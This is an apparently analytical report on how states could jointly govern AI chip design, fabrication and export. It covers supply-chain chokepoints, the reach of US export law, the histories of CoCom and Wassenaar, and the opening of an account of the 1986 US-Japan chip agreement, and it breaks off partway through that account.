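# Governing the AI Chip Supply Chain Through Coalitions of Producing States

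## How AI chips are made and which states have a hold on them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training and running large AI models. No country makes one alone. American firms design most of the leading chips, a Taiwanese firm fabricates them, South Korean firms supply most of their memory, and the factories use machines and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. These five are the main producing states, those whose firms supply a step that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere. A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that cutting it off would stop production.

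Governments already use these positions, usually through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. A state can impose such controls alone, or unilaterally, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. A limited group of states can also agree on controls, which makes them plurilateral. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington think tank, puts the reported 2023 deal between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking tools in this category. Finally, states can act multilaterally, through an open body with a large membership and common rules. The study's example is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members must all consent before an item goes on the common control lists, a process that can take up to three years.

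Whether a group of producing states could govern the design, manufacture and export of AI chips depends first on who supplies what and whose laws still apply to the goods after export.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a Californian company, sells the most widely used AI chips. Its newest is the Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip originally designed for drawing images). Its flagship product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera central processors. Nvidia began volume shipments in the third quarter of 2026. The Korean news article *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) put the rate in early December at more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 GPUs.

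Nvidia's engineers design circuits with software from firms such as Synopsys and Cadence, both American. Arm, a Japanese-owned British company, licenses processor designs to much of the industry. MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* estimates that American firms hold 85% of the design stage and Chinese firms 5%. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% by value of the world's supply of two components that leading AI chips need, high-bandwidth memory and a form of advanced packaging.

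A factory prints a chip design onto silicon wafers layer by layer. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, deposit thin films and inspect the result. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. ASML also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. Factories depend mostly on three American firms, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and on Tokyo Electron of Japan for etching, deposition and inspection machines.

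Japan's hold is strongest in materials. Closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned web analysis, puts Japan's share at over 90% for photoresists and wafers, and at 96% for resist processing (coating wafers and developing the printed pattern). The 90% figure is plausible for photoresists but looks too high for wafers, since Taiwan, Germany and South Korea all have large wafer makers.

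TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Rubin on its 3-nanometre process, according to Lokmat Times' *Nvidia announces full production of Vera Rubin AI platform with TSMC chips* (2026). Smaller nanometre numbers denote newer generations of manufacturing. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5% of world foundry revenue, against 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every generation, including the simple ones in televisions, so they understate TSMC's hold on the newest chips. TSMC has the vast majority of world capacity at 3 and 5 nanometres, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Its share is smaller when the market also includes companies that make chips of their own design.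 Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to reach 44% of that wider market in 2026.

Processors of this kind can compute faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. Each Rubin processor therefore has eight stacks of memory chips beside it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and one NVL72 rack has 576 stacks. Three companies make HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts their shares for the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for the American firm Micron, which gives the two South Korean makers more than four fifths of the market. The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* cites industry estimates that give them an even larger share of the order for Rubin, with 60 to 70% for SK Hynix and 25 to 30% for Samsung.

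Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's method, known as CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with far denser wiring than conventional packaging allows. TSMC's share of CoWoS is near-total partly because the process is its own. Closelooknet estimates that TSMC and ASE, another Taiwanese company, together account for roughly 75% of comparable packaging across all manufacturers. Nvidia is adding capacity with the American firm Amkor and with SPIL, a Taiwanese subsidiary of ASE. It buys the substrates that the packages sit on from Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea.

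Server assembly is the least concentrated step. Taiwan's Foxconn is reportedly the main maker of Rubin servers, but NVIDIA (2026) also lists Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn, Dell, Supermicro and about two dozen others. It reports more than 350 factories in 30 countries across the whole supply chain. A state that withdrew its assemblers would cause delay and expense, but competitors elsewhere could take over much of the work.

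Scarcity matters as well as market share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, that HBM then became the bottleneck, and that the HBM shortage will probably last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines to equip them. Advanced processor wafers were easier to get, because the four big AI chip designers used only about 12% of them and could outbid makers of phones and PCs. A restriction on HBM or CoWoS packaging would fall almost entirely on AI chips, while a restriction on 3-nanometre wafers would also affect smartphones.

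### Licences, control lists and the reach of US law

Anyone who applies to the US government for a licence to export AI chips must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract and state the total computing performance of the goods, according to the August 2026 text of the rules at CustomsMobile. The licence generally covers no more than the quantity on the order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sets US export controls. Its control list assigns each item a code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. CSIS describes three further kinds of US control. End-user controls restrict sales to named organisations, chiefly those on the Entity List. End-use controls restrict otherwise freely traded goods when the buyer plans to use them for a particular purpose, such as producing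 advanced chips in China. Service controls restrict what American people and firms can do, even when every item involved is foreign.

American jurisdiction extends well beyond American territory. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations, covers all goods in the United States and all US-origin goods anywhere. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain enough American content or derive from American technology. Whether an item within this scope needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

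Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product containing American parts is normally outside US jurisdiction if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for products going to a few heavily sanctioned states, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as US-origin items that would need a licence or a formal licence exception for the product's final destination, so the same machine can have more controlled content when shipped to China than when shipped to Taiwan. For example, if a $100 million European machine contains $15 million of American parts that need a licence for China, its controlled content is 15% and the ordinary rule leaves it outside US jurisdiction.

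For certain advanced chipmaking tools, however, BIS has cut the threshold to zero. If such a tool is going to Macau or to a state under a US arms embargo, such as China, a single US-origin chip inside it brings the tool under US jurisdiction unless an exemption applies. For one class of lithography machine, the zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands did in September 2024. A unilateral rule can thus reward other states for adopting similar controls.

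The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) can apply to a product with no American parts. It is a family of rules, most of which test both the product and its destination or user. Under the version for AI chips, the product must be of a listed type, which includes anything under code 3A090. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology. Rubin meets both of these alternatives, since it is designed with American software and made in TSMC factories that use American machines. The destination test now covers "any location worldwide", so a Rubin GPU shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is subject to US export law even if it never enters the United States.

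Whether that sale needs a licence is a separate question, and the answer depends heavily on where the buyer is based. Under current rules, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a buyer in any country outside the United States needs a licence for the most capable chips if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed state. This requirement dates from November 2023, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains why BIS had to restate it. In January 2025 the agency folded it into the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of worldwide licensing. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, which left exporters unsure about the older one. Where a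 licence is needed, the agency finally decides each application. Applications to sell AI chips to China long faced a presumption of denial, in effect a ban, but in January 2026 BIS (2026) moved some chips to case-by-case review.

Other producing states' export controls extend much less far beyond their borders. CSIS found no American ally with a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no comparable rule. This defeated much of the purpose of the licensing requirement.

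For one Rubin GPU on its way to a customer, the laws apply as follows.

| Step | Law of the place | Reach of US law |
|---|---|---|
| Design and design software (United States) | US law | Full: US-origin software and know-how stay under US jurisdiction wherever they go |
| Lithography machine for TSMC (Netherlands) | Dutch licence, under a national regulation that EU law permits on grounds of public security | Ordinary de minimis rule; the special rules for tools concern deliveries to China and similar destinations |
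| Photoresist (Japan) | Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Ordinary de minimis rule |
| Fabrication (Taiwan) | Taiwanese export law, plus limits on help from citizens and firms to China's chip industry | FDPR, because of American design software and factory equipment |
| HBM (mainly South Korea) | South Korean export law, plus a statute against leaks of industrial technology | US controls since December 2024, with an FDPR that covers sales from South Korea |
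| Packaging (mainly Taiwan) | As for fabrication | FDPR, with a presumption that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip |
| Server assembly (many countries) | Law of each country | FDPR, since finished AI servers are on the control list too |
| Sale to the customer | Law of the country of shipment | Licence if the customer's headquarters or parent is in China or another arms-embargoed state |

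American law thus applies in some form at every step, while Taiwanese and Dutch law mostly governs exports from Taiwan and the Netherlands. But legal jurisdiction gives a state less power than control of supply. To restrict sales of ASML's machines and Japan's resists, the United States needs either a legal basis for jurisdiction or the cooperation of the government concerned. After the October 2022 controls, a US official told Reuters that they "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". That danger includes backfilling, in which a supplier in one state makes the sales that another state has forbidden its own firms to make.

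### What a coalition might govern, and to what end

A coalition could regulate the design, fabrication or export of chips, and it would need different members for each.

Design rules would specify what a chip must or must not be able to do. A state might require chips to have a built-in counter that records how much computing they perform, or a way to confirm their location. Because most leading designers are in the United States, the US government could impose much of this alone. Developing the technology would be harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says on-chip metering still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use four more years.

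Rules on fabrication bind the factories, which know what they are making before any customer receives it. BIS (2025) issued a due diligence rule of this kind for foundries and packaging firms in January 2025. The presumption about advanced processors in the table is an example of this approach. Taiwan is indispensable to such rules, and so are the suppliers of chipmaking tools, who can decide whether a factory gets built.

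Export rules determine who receives finished chips and on what terms. They are the oldest and best-tested of these instruments, but they involve the most states, because factories in many countries ship servers containing the chips and buyers can resell them.

One purpose of such rules is to hold back a rival. BIS said its December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools and HBM was intended to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips in certain destinations. A year earlier, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, had said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

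Members also want to be sure of getting enough chips, memory and materials for themselves, whatever happens to trade or to Taiwan. This aim can conflict with their commercial interest in exports. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that US policy on the H200, an older Nvidia chip, requires exporters to show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

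The remaining aim is to make AI development safer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the general case for doing this through chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that few firms make. Suppliers can refuse to sell them, and officials can count those that are sold. Training a large model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power, which makes the activity detectable. Governments could use these properties to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules. One option is conditional access, in which chips go only to states or firms that meet agreed rules on their use. The paper also warns of drawbacks, including threats to privacy, concentration of power, and a stronger incentive for excluded states to build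 their own supply chain.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could use the supply chain to verify a treaty. They would locate chips at a known starting point, for instance by monitoring fabrication plants, and then track them through visits, cameras or secure hardware on the chip. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres.

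The goals of denying China chips and making AI safer partly overlap. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls concentrate AI chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that must consent to a treaty. But their scheme also requires some participation from the countries being inspected, and they ask readers to imagine the United States and China inspecting each other. A coalition meant to keep advanced chips from China has little to offer China in return for letting inspectors in.

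## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

For more than four decades, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict the technology its members could sell to the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members and weaker rules. Its members include Russia, which has blocked additions to the arrangement's control lists since 2022.

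### How CoCom worked

In 1949 Britain and France, alarmed by Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb, began negotiating with other European governments on a common list of goods to withhold from the East. By January 1950 nine states had agreed on lists and set up a committee in Paris, which became known as CoCom, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress (Casey, 2023). Japan, Australia and most of NATO later joined, but CoCom never had more than 17 members. Of today's five main producing states, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were members, while Taiwan and South Korea were not.

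CoCom had no treaty. Wrubel's 1989 law journal article, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes it as a gentlemen's agreement that members carried out through their own laws. It had about a dozen permanent staff, a budget of roughly $500,000 and, before 1976, no computer system. Its existence was secret until 1953, and it never published its lists. Secrecy let European governments deny taking part, which protected them from criticism at home and made Soviet retaliation less likely.

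CoCom's members had a financial reason to cooperate, because the Battle Act of 1951 denied US aid to any country that allowed exports of strategic goods to the communist states. They also gained information by cooperating. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, on whose history Casey draws, argues that CoCom let each government know what all the others were willing to embargo. A government could then give up a sale with less fear that a neighbour would secretly make it.

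CoCom kept three lists, for nuclear goods, for munitions, and for industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. The industrial list, which included computers, covered items designed or used mainly for making weapons and items that embodied know-how of direct military value. It also covered goods that were in short supply in the communist states, if the shortage was militarily important and those states were unlikely to overcome it by themselves. Adding or removing an item required the consent of every member.

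A firm that wanted to sell a listed industrial product to the Soviet Union applied to its own government. That government could decide alone on roughly the less sensitive half of the list, but had to ask CoCom for an exception for the rest. The other members had 18 days to respond, with a possible two-week extension, and any one of them could block the sale. Its partners noticed that the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member and also vetoed the most.

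CoCom left enforcement to national customs services and police. Under one shared procedure, the buyer's government certified that the goods were coming to its territory, confirmed their arrival and promised that nobody would re-export them without its approval. CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the rules. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, but changed its mind when it learned that similar presses were available from France, and took the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had already exported such machines without asking CoCom. CoCom turned down the American request because France never admitted this. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the order, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

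### Computer thresholds

CoCom controlled computers by their performance. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War* reports that in the 1970s the United States let Britain sell its slower machines to the East to keep Britain engaged in CoCom, while strictly controlling sales of faster ones.

By the 1980s, CoCom rated computers mainly by their processing data rate, in millions of bits per second. In July 1984 the members raised the ceiling on this rate by half, to 48, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Allies to Restrict Computer-Technology Exports to Soviet Bloc* (1984). They lifted controls on the Apple II and most other popular personal computers, but extended the embargo on designs and know-how for making computers. Any machine rated at 48 or above needed an exception from all 15 of the then members. Pentagon officials called this level a "red line", while Commerce officials said it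 only prompted closer scrutiny, according to the news report *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*.

Tech Monitor, a computer-industry news service, reported that the ceiling rose again, from 48 to 78 for the Soviet bloc and from 285 to 550 for China, which CoCom treated more leniently. In May 1990 the White House (1990) proposed ending controls on all computers rated up to 275 and dropping 30 of the 120 categories on the industrial list, an approach it described as "higher fences around fewer goods". The members cut the list by a third that year and, according to Tech Monitor, agreed a year later to halve what remained.

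Even so, the limits lagged behind the market. Officials now measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and by 1993 the US licensing threshold was 12.5 MTOPS. According to Washington Monthly, an ordinary personal computer with an Intel 486 chip reached that level, and manufacturers were about to mass-produce machines 16 times as fast. A US National Academies panel had already concluded that advances in computing made fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete, and suggested tying them to the pace of progress instead.

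Competition from outside CoCom put further pressure on the limits. In June 1993 the American computer maker Sun Microsystems complained that it was losing sales to Taiwanese and South Korean firms, whose governments were not members (Johnston 1998, *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*). That October the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS.

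The United States and Japan also controlled supercomputer exports through a separate, much smaller arrangement, which is the closest Cold War parallel to a coalition of AI chip producers. They negotiated it in 1984, after Japan learned to build the machines in the early 1980s. Johnston judges that the arrangement worked until the second half of the decade. Supercomputers were large, few and dependent on long-term support from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly acquire and run one in secret. Then engineers learned to get similar performance by linking many ordinary processors, which far more firms could supply. American manufacturers also complained that Japan enforced the rules more loosely and that Japanese firms were winning orders closed to American ones.

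### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machine tools. The convicted spy John Walker and his family had passed US Navy secrets to the Soviet Union, which learned from them that the Americans could track its submarines by their propeller noise. Quieter propellers needed more precise blades. The milling machines that could cut these blades moved along many axes at once, and CoCom banned the sale of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc.

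In 1981 a Soviet trade organisation bought four nine-axis machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba, through a small Japanese trading firm. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives the price as $17.4 million. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the machines' computer controllers. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for less advanced equipment. Both governments granted licences. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines for $10.7 million and passed them off as drilling machines.

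Japanese and Pentagon officials gave different accounts of how the scheme came to light. Japanese officials said the trading firm's Moscow manager threatened to reveal it unless someone paid him, and that he wrote to CoCom when nobody did. Pentagon officials said they had pieced it together from a series of clues. A Detroit newspaper broke the story in April 1987. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reported that an investigation commissioned by Toshiba found that staff had burned records and silenced whistle-blowers.

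The criminal penalties were light. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The three-year limit on prosecution had expired for the machines, so the convictions covered only parts and software supplied later. Administrative penalties cost far more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with communist countries for a year, a loss that King's College London puts at over $100 million. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading arm and charged its manager.

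Members of Congress wanted to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group. The Reagan administration objected that other countries might retaliate and that CoCom's members might become less willing to take part. Large American companies lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba's products. Apple, for example, had no other source for one of its printers. Narrower sanctions took effect in December 1988 under the White House's *Executive Order 12661* (1988). For three years, they barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and government purchases from those two firms and their parents.

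The reforms that followed were mainly to national law. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five, extended the time limit for prosecution and planned to more than double its staff of 34 export inspectors. Norway, which had six licensing officials, planned to hire more and proposed a new export control law. The US Commerce Department's licensing office alone had 488. When a coalition relies on national enforcement, exporters can evade its controls through the member with the weakest licensing office. Both companies had obtained their permits with false descriptions that nobody checked.

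How much damage the sales did is uncertain. One Pentagon official estimated that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on submarine detection to make up for them, and other estimates ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. But American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* describes a Norwegian police report that a Kongsberg subsidiary sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices between 1974 and 1984. If the report is correct, Toshiba's machines were not the first Western help that Soviet shipyards received.

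### Effects on the Soviet bloc and on the alliance

The Soviet Union did fall behind in computing. Johnston cites a 1991 joint study by the American and Russian academies of sciences, which found that Russian manufacturers had not yet matched Intel's 386 chip, by then standard in American desktop computers.

CoCom probably widened that gap and made catching up more expensive, but the evidence does not show by how much. Soviet engineers obtained a great deal despite the embargo. Their mainframes copied IBM's, and a US government report estimated that as many as 5,000 Soviet military research projects benefited from Western technology in the 1980s. Goods leaked through Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, which were not members. In a 1986 case described in Physics Today, 40 American-made workstations went from West Germany to a Belgian distributor and then on to Vienna. Thane Gustafson, a specialist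 on the Soviet economy whose work Wrubel cites, found that Soviet industry made poor use even of the Western equipment it acquired, which suggests it would have lagged behind without any embargo.

Within CoCom, the United States often wanted to slow the whole Soviet economy, while its European partners wanted to withhold only goods with a clear military use. American exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952. The Korean War and the first Soviet atomic bomb briefly persuaded the Europeans to accept a broad embargo, but by the mid-1950s they were pressing CoCom to relax it. The narrower approach prevailed for most of the next forty years. The costs of the embargo were unequal. In the early 1980s, trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports but 2 to 6% of the total trade of the larger European countries.

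US re-export rules caused particular resentment. The United States was the only member that required foreign companies to get its permission before reselling American goods or technical data to a third country. Some allies thought this infringed their sovereignty, and Western European critics called it technological imperialism. They also suspected Washington of delaying their exception requests to give its own firms an advantage. In 1989, according to Physics Today, Britain refused to submit a computer-related sale to CoCom, arguing that the technology was harmless.

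Today's foreign direct product rule provokes similar complaints. Kevin Wolf, who ran US export controls at the Commerce Department from 2010 to 2017, has said that some allies "bristle" at it while others privately welcome it. Those that welcome it share the American concerns but lack the legal powers or political support to act on them.

### Wassenaar and the Russian veto

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many members saw CoCom as an obstacle to bringing Russia into the world economy. The members closed it on 31 March 1994. Two years later, they joined Russia and other states in creating the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2023) counts 33 founding members and 42 today, and Taiwan is not among them.

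Wassenaar has no list of target countries, and its founding documents say that it is not directed against any state. Its members agree on what to control, but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. No member can veto another's exports, and a government may approve a sale that another has refused. Adding an item to the control lists requires consensus, so any one member can block a new control.

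National discretion soon affected the chip industry. When China began Project 909, a 1990s programme to develop its own chips, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers sold it sensitive chipmaking tools. CSIS reports that American officials were still discussing whether to license sales by American firms at the time.

The consensus rule became a much greater problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in mid-2026 that Russia had been vetoing new entries on the control lists, and that Wassenaar had failed to adopt several major proposals since the invasion. The older entries remain in force, and the European Union still bases its common list on them. But the lists have fallen behind the technology, much as CoCom's computer thresholds did, although CoCom's members were able to agree on changes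 to theirs.

### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

The response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine provided a model for working around the veto in Wassenaar. The United States required licences for a wide range of exports to Russia and Belarus and used the foreign direct product rule to extend the requirement to foreign-made goods. It then exempted countries that committed to substantially similar controls, and 37 did so. Firms in those countries would follow their own governments' rules instead of Washington's. The 2023 deal on chipmaking tools also bypassed Wassenaar.

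Several governments then applied the method to items that Wassenaar could not add to its lists. SIPRI reports that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) at Wassenaar and later adopted them as national or EU measures. These controls apply to exports in general, unlike the 2022 measures, which targeted Russia and Belarus.

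The United States published its version in September 2024. The BIS rule covered quantum computers and their components, certain chipmaking tools, 3D printers for metal parts, and the know-how for making gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the newest generations of chips. It required a licence to export these items to any destination, but created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items. BIS keeps a table of the countries and items that qualify, which it can extend as more governments adopt such controls.

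An American company can use the exception to send a listed quantum-computer component to Britain without an individual licence, because Britain has a matching control. If the British buyer later wants to send the component to China, it needs permission from both the British and US governments. A company in a country without a matching control can't receive the component until the US grants a licence. Its government can remove this requirement by adopting the control.

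This arrangement needs no new institution, and Russia cannot block it, but it leaves out much of what CoCom did. Two governments can control the same tool and still make different decisions when a Chinese customer applies to buy it, because the exception is open to countries with matching controls even if their licensing policies differ. Members also have no way to challenge each other's decisions. The arrangement depends on Washington to write the rules and keep the table up to date. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments.

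### Proposals for a successor

Wassenaar is one of four multilateral export control regimes. The others cover nuclear goods, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. Calls for a fifth regime, closer to CoCom, began soon after Wassenaar was founded. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked for one in 1999, in a report on technology transfers to China. Interest faded after the attacks of September 2001, when the US government turned its attention to terrorism, and revived around 2020. In February 2023, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said he believed a fifth regime was needed. Chips for Peace, a proposal to tie access to chips to AI safety rules, also cites CoCom as a model.

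Wolf makes the fullest case in *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. He argues that unilateral American controls do not last long, because foreign companies can replace the American parts, software and machines that bring their products under US law, and each new control gives them more reason to do so. Informal cooperation of the kind that followed the invasion of Ukraine may also fade unless governments build it into their laws and routines. Wolf and his colleague Emily Weinstein therefore propose a permanent group of close allies that would work alongside Wassenaar. The group would adopt the controls that Russia blocks and address issues outside the existing regimes' mandates, such as economic security and human rights abuses.

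Wolf thinks allied governments need better laws whether or not such a group forms. Most European states had to impose their 2022 controls on Russia under sanctions law, because their export control laws gave them no power to act outside the multilateral regimes. He proposes ten standards for national agencies. Agencies should be able to control items not on any multilateral list, and to restrict exports to a particular country, user or purpose. They should also coordinate licensing decisions and share intelligence about violations. In return, members would face fewer restrictions on trade with one another and would promise not to use controls for protectionism.

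CSIS focuses more on membership. It wants a coalition that includes Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have significant chip industries but are not in Wassenaar. Members would give each other advance notice of exports and coordinate customs checks and inspections of buyers. Including Taiwan would close the largest gap in Wassenaar's coverage of AI chips.

Wolf himself lists nine objections to a new regime. Probably the most serious is that other governments have little reason to join. Joining would mean more controls and fewer sales for their companies, which could otherwise take the business that American firms give up. The United States could offer aid in the 1950s, but its main means of persuasion now are easier access to American technology, as in the 2024 exception, and the threat of applying US law to foreign companies.

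Retaliation is another obstacle. Since 2023 China has restricted exports of critical minerals and the technology for processing them, and it has used export controls to punish Japan over remarks about Taiwan. CoCom's members could keep their lists secret and deny taking part, but modern export controls are published regulations. Some allied officials are also reluctant to name a target country. Casey notes that Europe's economy is far more closely tied to China's than it was to the Soviet Union's, and Washington struggled to win European support for strict controls even during the Cold War.

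Other critics doubt that a new body is worth the effort. Scott Jones, an export control specialist whom Casey cites, argued in 2021 that ad hoc deals over chokepoint technologies could achieve most of what a new CoCom would. Governments have since agreed on controls on Russia, on chipmaking tools and on the items in the 2024 rule without founding an organisation, which partly supports his view. But each deal covered only certain goods or destinations. Wolf pointed out that the chipmaking deal left Dutch and Japanese citizens free to help Chinese factories in ways that US law prohibits for Americans.

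Bromley and Maletta object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that many states agree to control weapons-related goods because the existing regimes' lists apply to all destinations and rest on shared security aims. If leading members use export controls to hold back a particular rival, other states may come to see the whole system as a tool of economic competition. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members reconsider China's long-stalled application to join Wassenaar, although they concede that this would be very difficult at present. Admitting China would also give a second major power a veto over the control lists.

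Wolf accepts that the objections he lists are valid but thinks they can be overcome. According to SIPRI, the proposals for alternatives to the existing regimes had made little progress by mid-2026.

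## The 1986 US-Japan chip agreement and the World Semiconductor Council

CoCom restricted what its members could sell to adversaries. In 1986 two members, the United States and Japan, agreed on prices and market shares in their own chip trade. Their agreement is the main historical case of chip-producing states managing the market itself. Memory prices rose while it was in force, an international trade panel ruled against part of it, and South Korean firms outside it prospered. After it expired, the American and Japanese industries founded the World Semiconductor Council, which now includes both China and Taiwan.

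### The memory trade before 1986

The dispute centred on dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips in which a computer keeps the data it is working on. One firm's DRAM could replace another's, so producers competed on price. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived about every three years, which left little time to earn back the cost of research and factories. Each extra chip cost little to make, so firms were tempted to undercut one another when demand was weak.

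Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the DRAM market fell from 70% to 20%, while Japan's rose from under 30% to about 75%, according to *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996). Douglas Irwin is an economist who worked on the staff of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers when the 1986 agreement was new. He writes that a slump in computer sales in 1985 shrank the memory market by 60%. Of the American firms that sold DRAMs to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business.

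American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, or exporting at less than a fair price. Micron filed a complaint about 64K DRAMs, which store about 64,000 bits. Intel and two other firms complained about EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. The US Commerce Department then opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above. Its preliminary findings would have meant duties of about 20 to 109% on those DRAMs and 22 to 188% on EPROMs. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), Irwin cautions that these figures do not prove Japanese firms were selling at a loss, because the Department compared their prices with its own estimate of costs plus a minimum profit of 8%. The one firm that supplied verifiable profit data on 64K chips had earned more than 8% in early 1985.

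American chipmakers also complained that they could not sell in Japan. In 1984 they had 83% of chip sales in the United States and 55% in Europe, but only 11% in Japan. Few official barriers remained, and in 1985 the two governments agreed to abolish their tariffs on chips. But large Japanese electronics groups made many of their own chips and bought others from long-standing partners. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, argued that this amounted to a closed market, though Irwin calls its evidence circumstantial.

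### What the two governments agreed

Almost nobody except Micron wanted the anti-dumping duties to take effect. The duties would have helped foreign computer makers by making memory more expensive in the United States than elsewhere, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips in other markets. Early in 1986, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) offered a minimum price on exports to the United States. The American industry rejected the offer because it did not cover those other markets, known as third countries.

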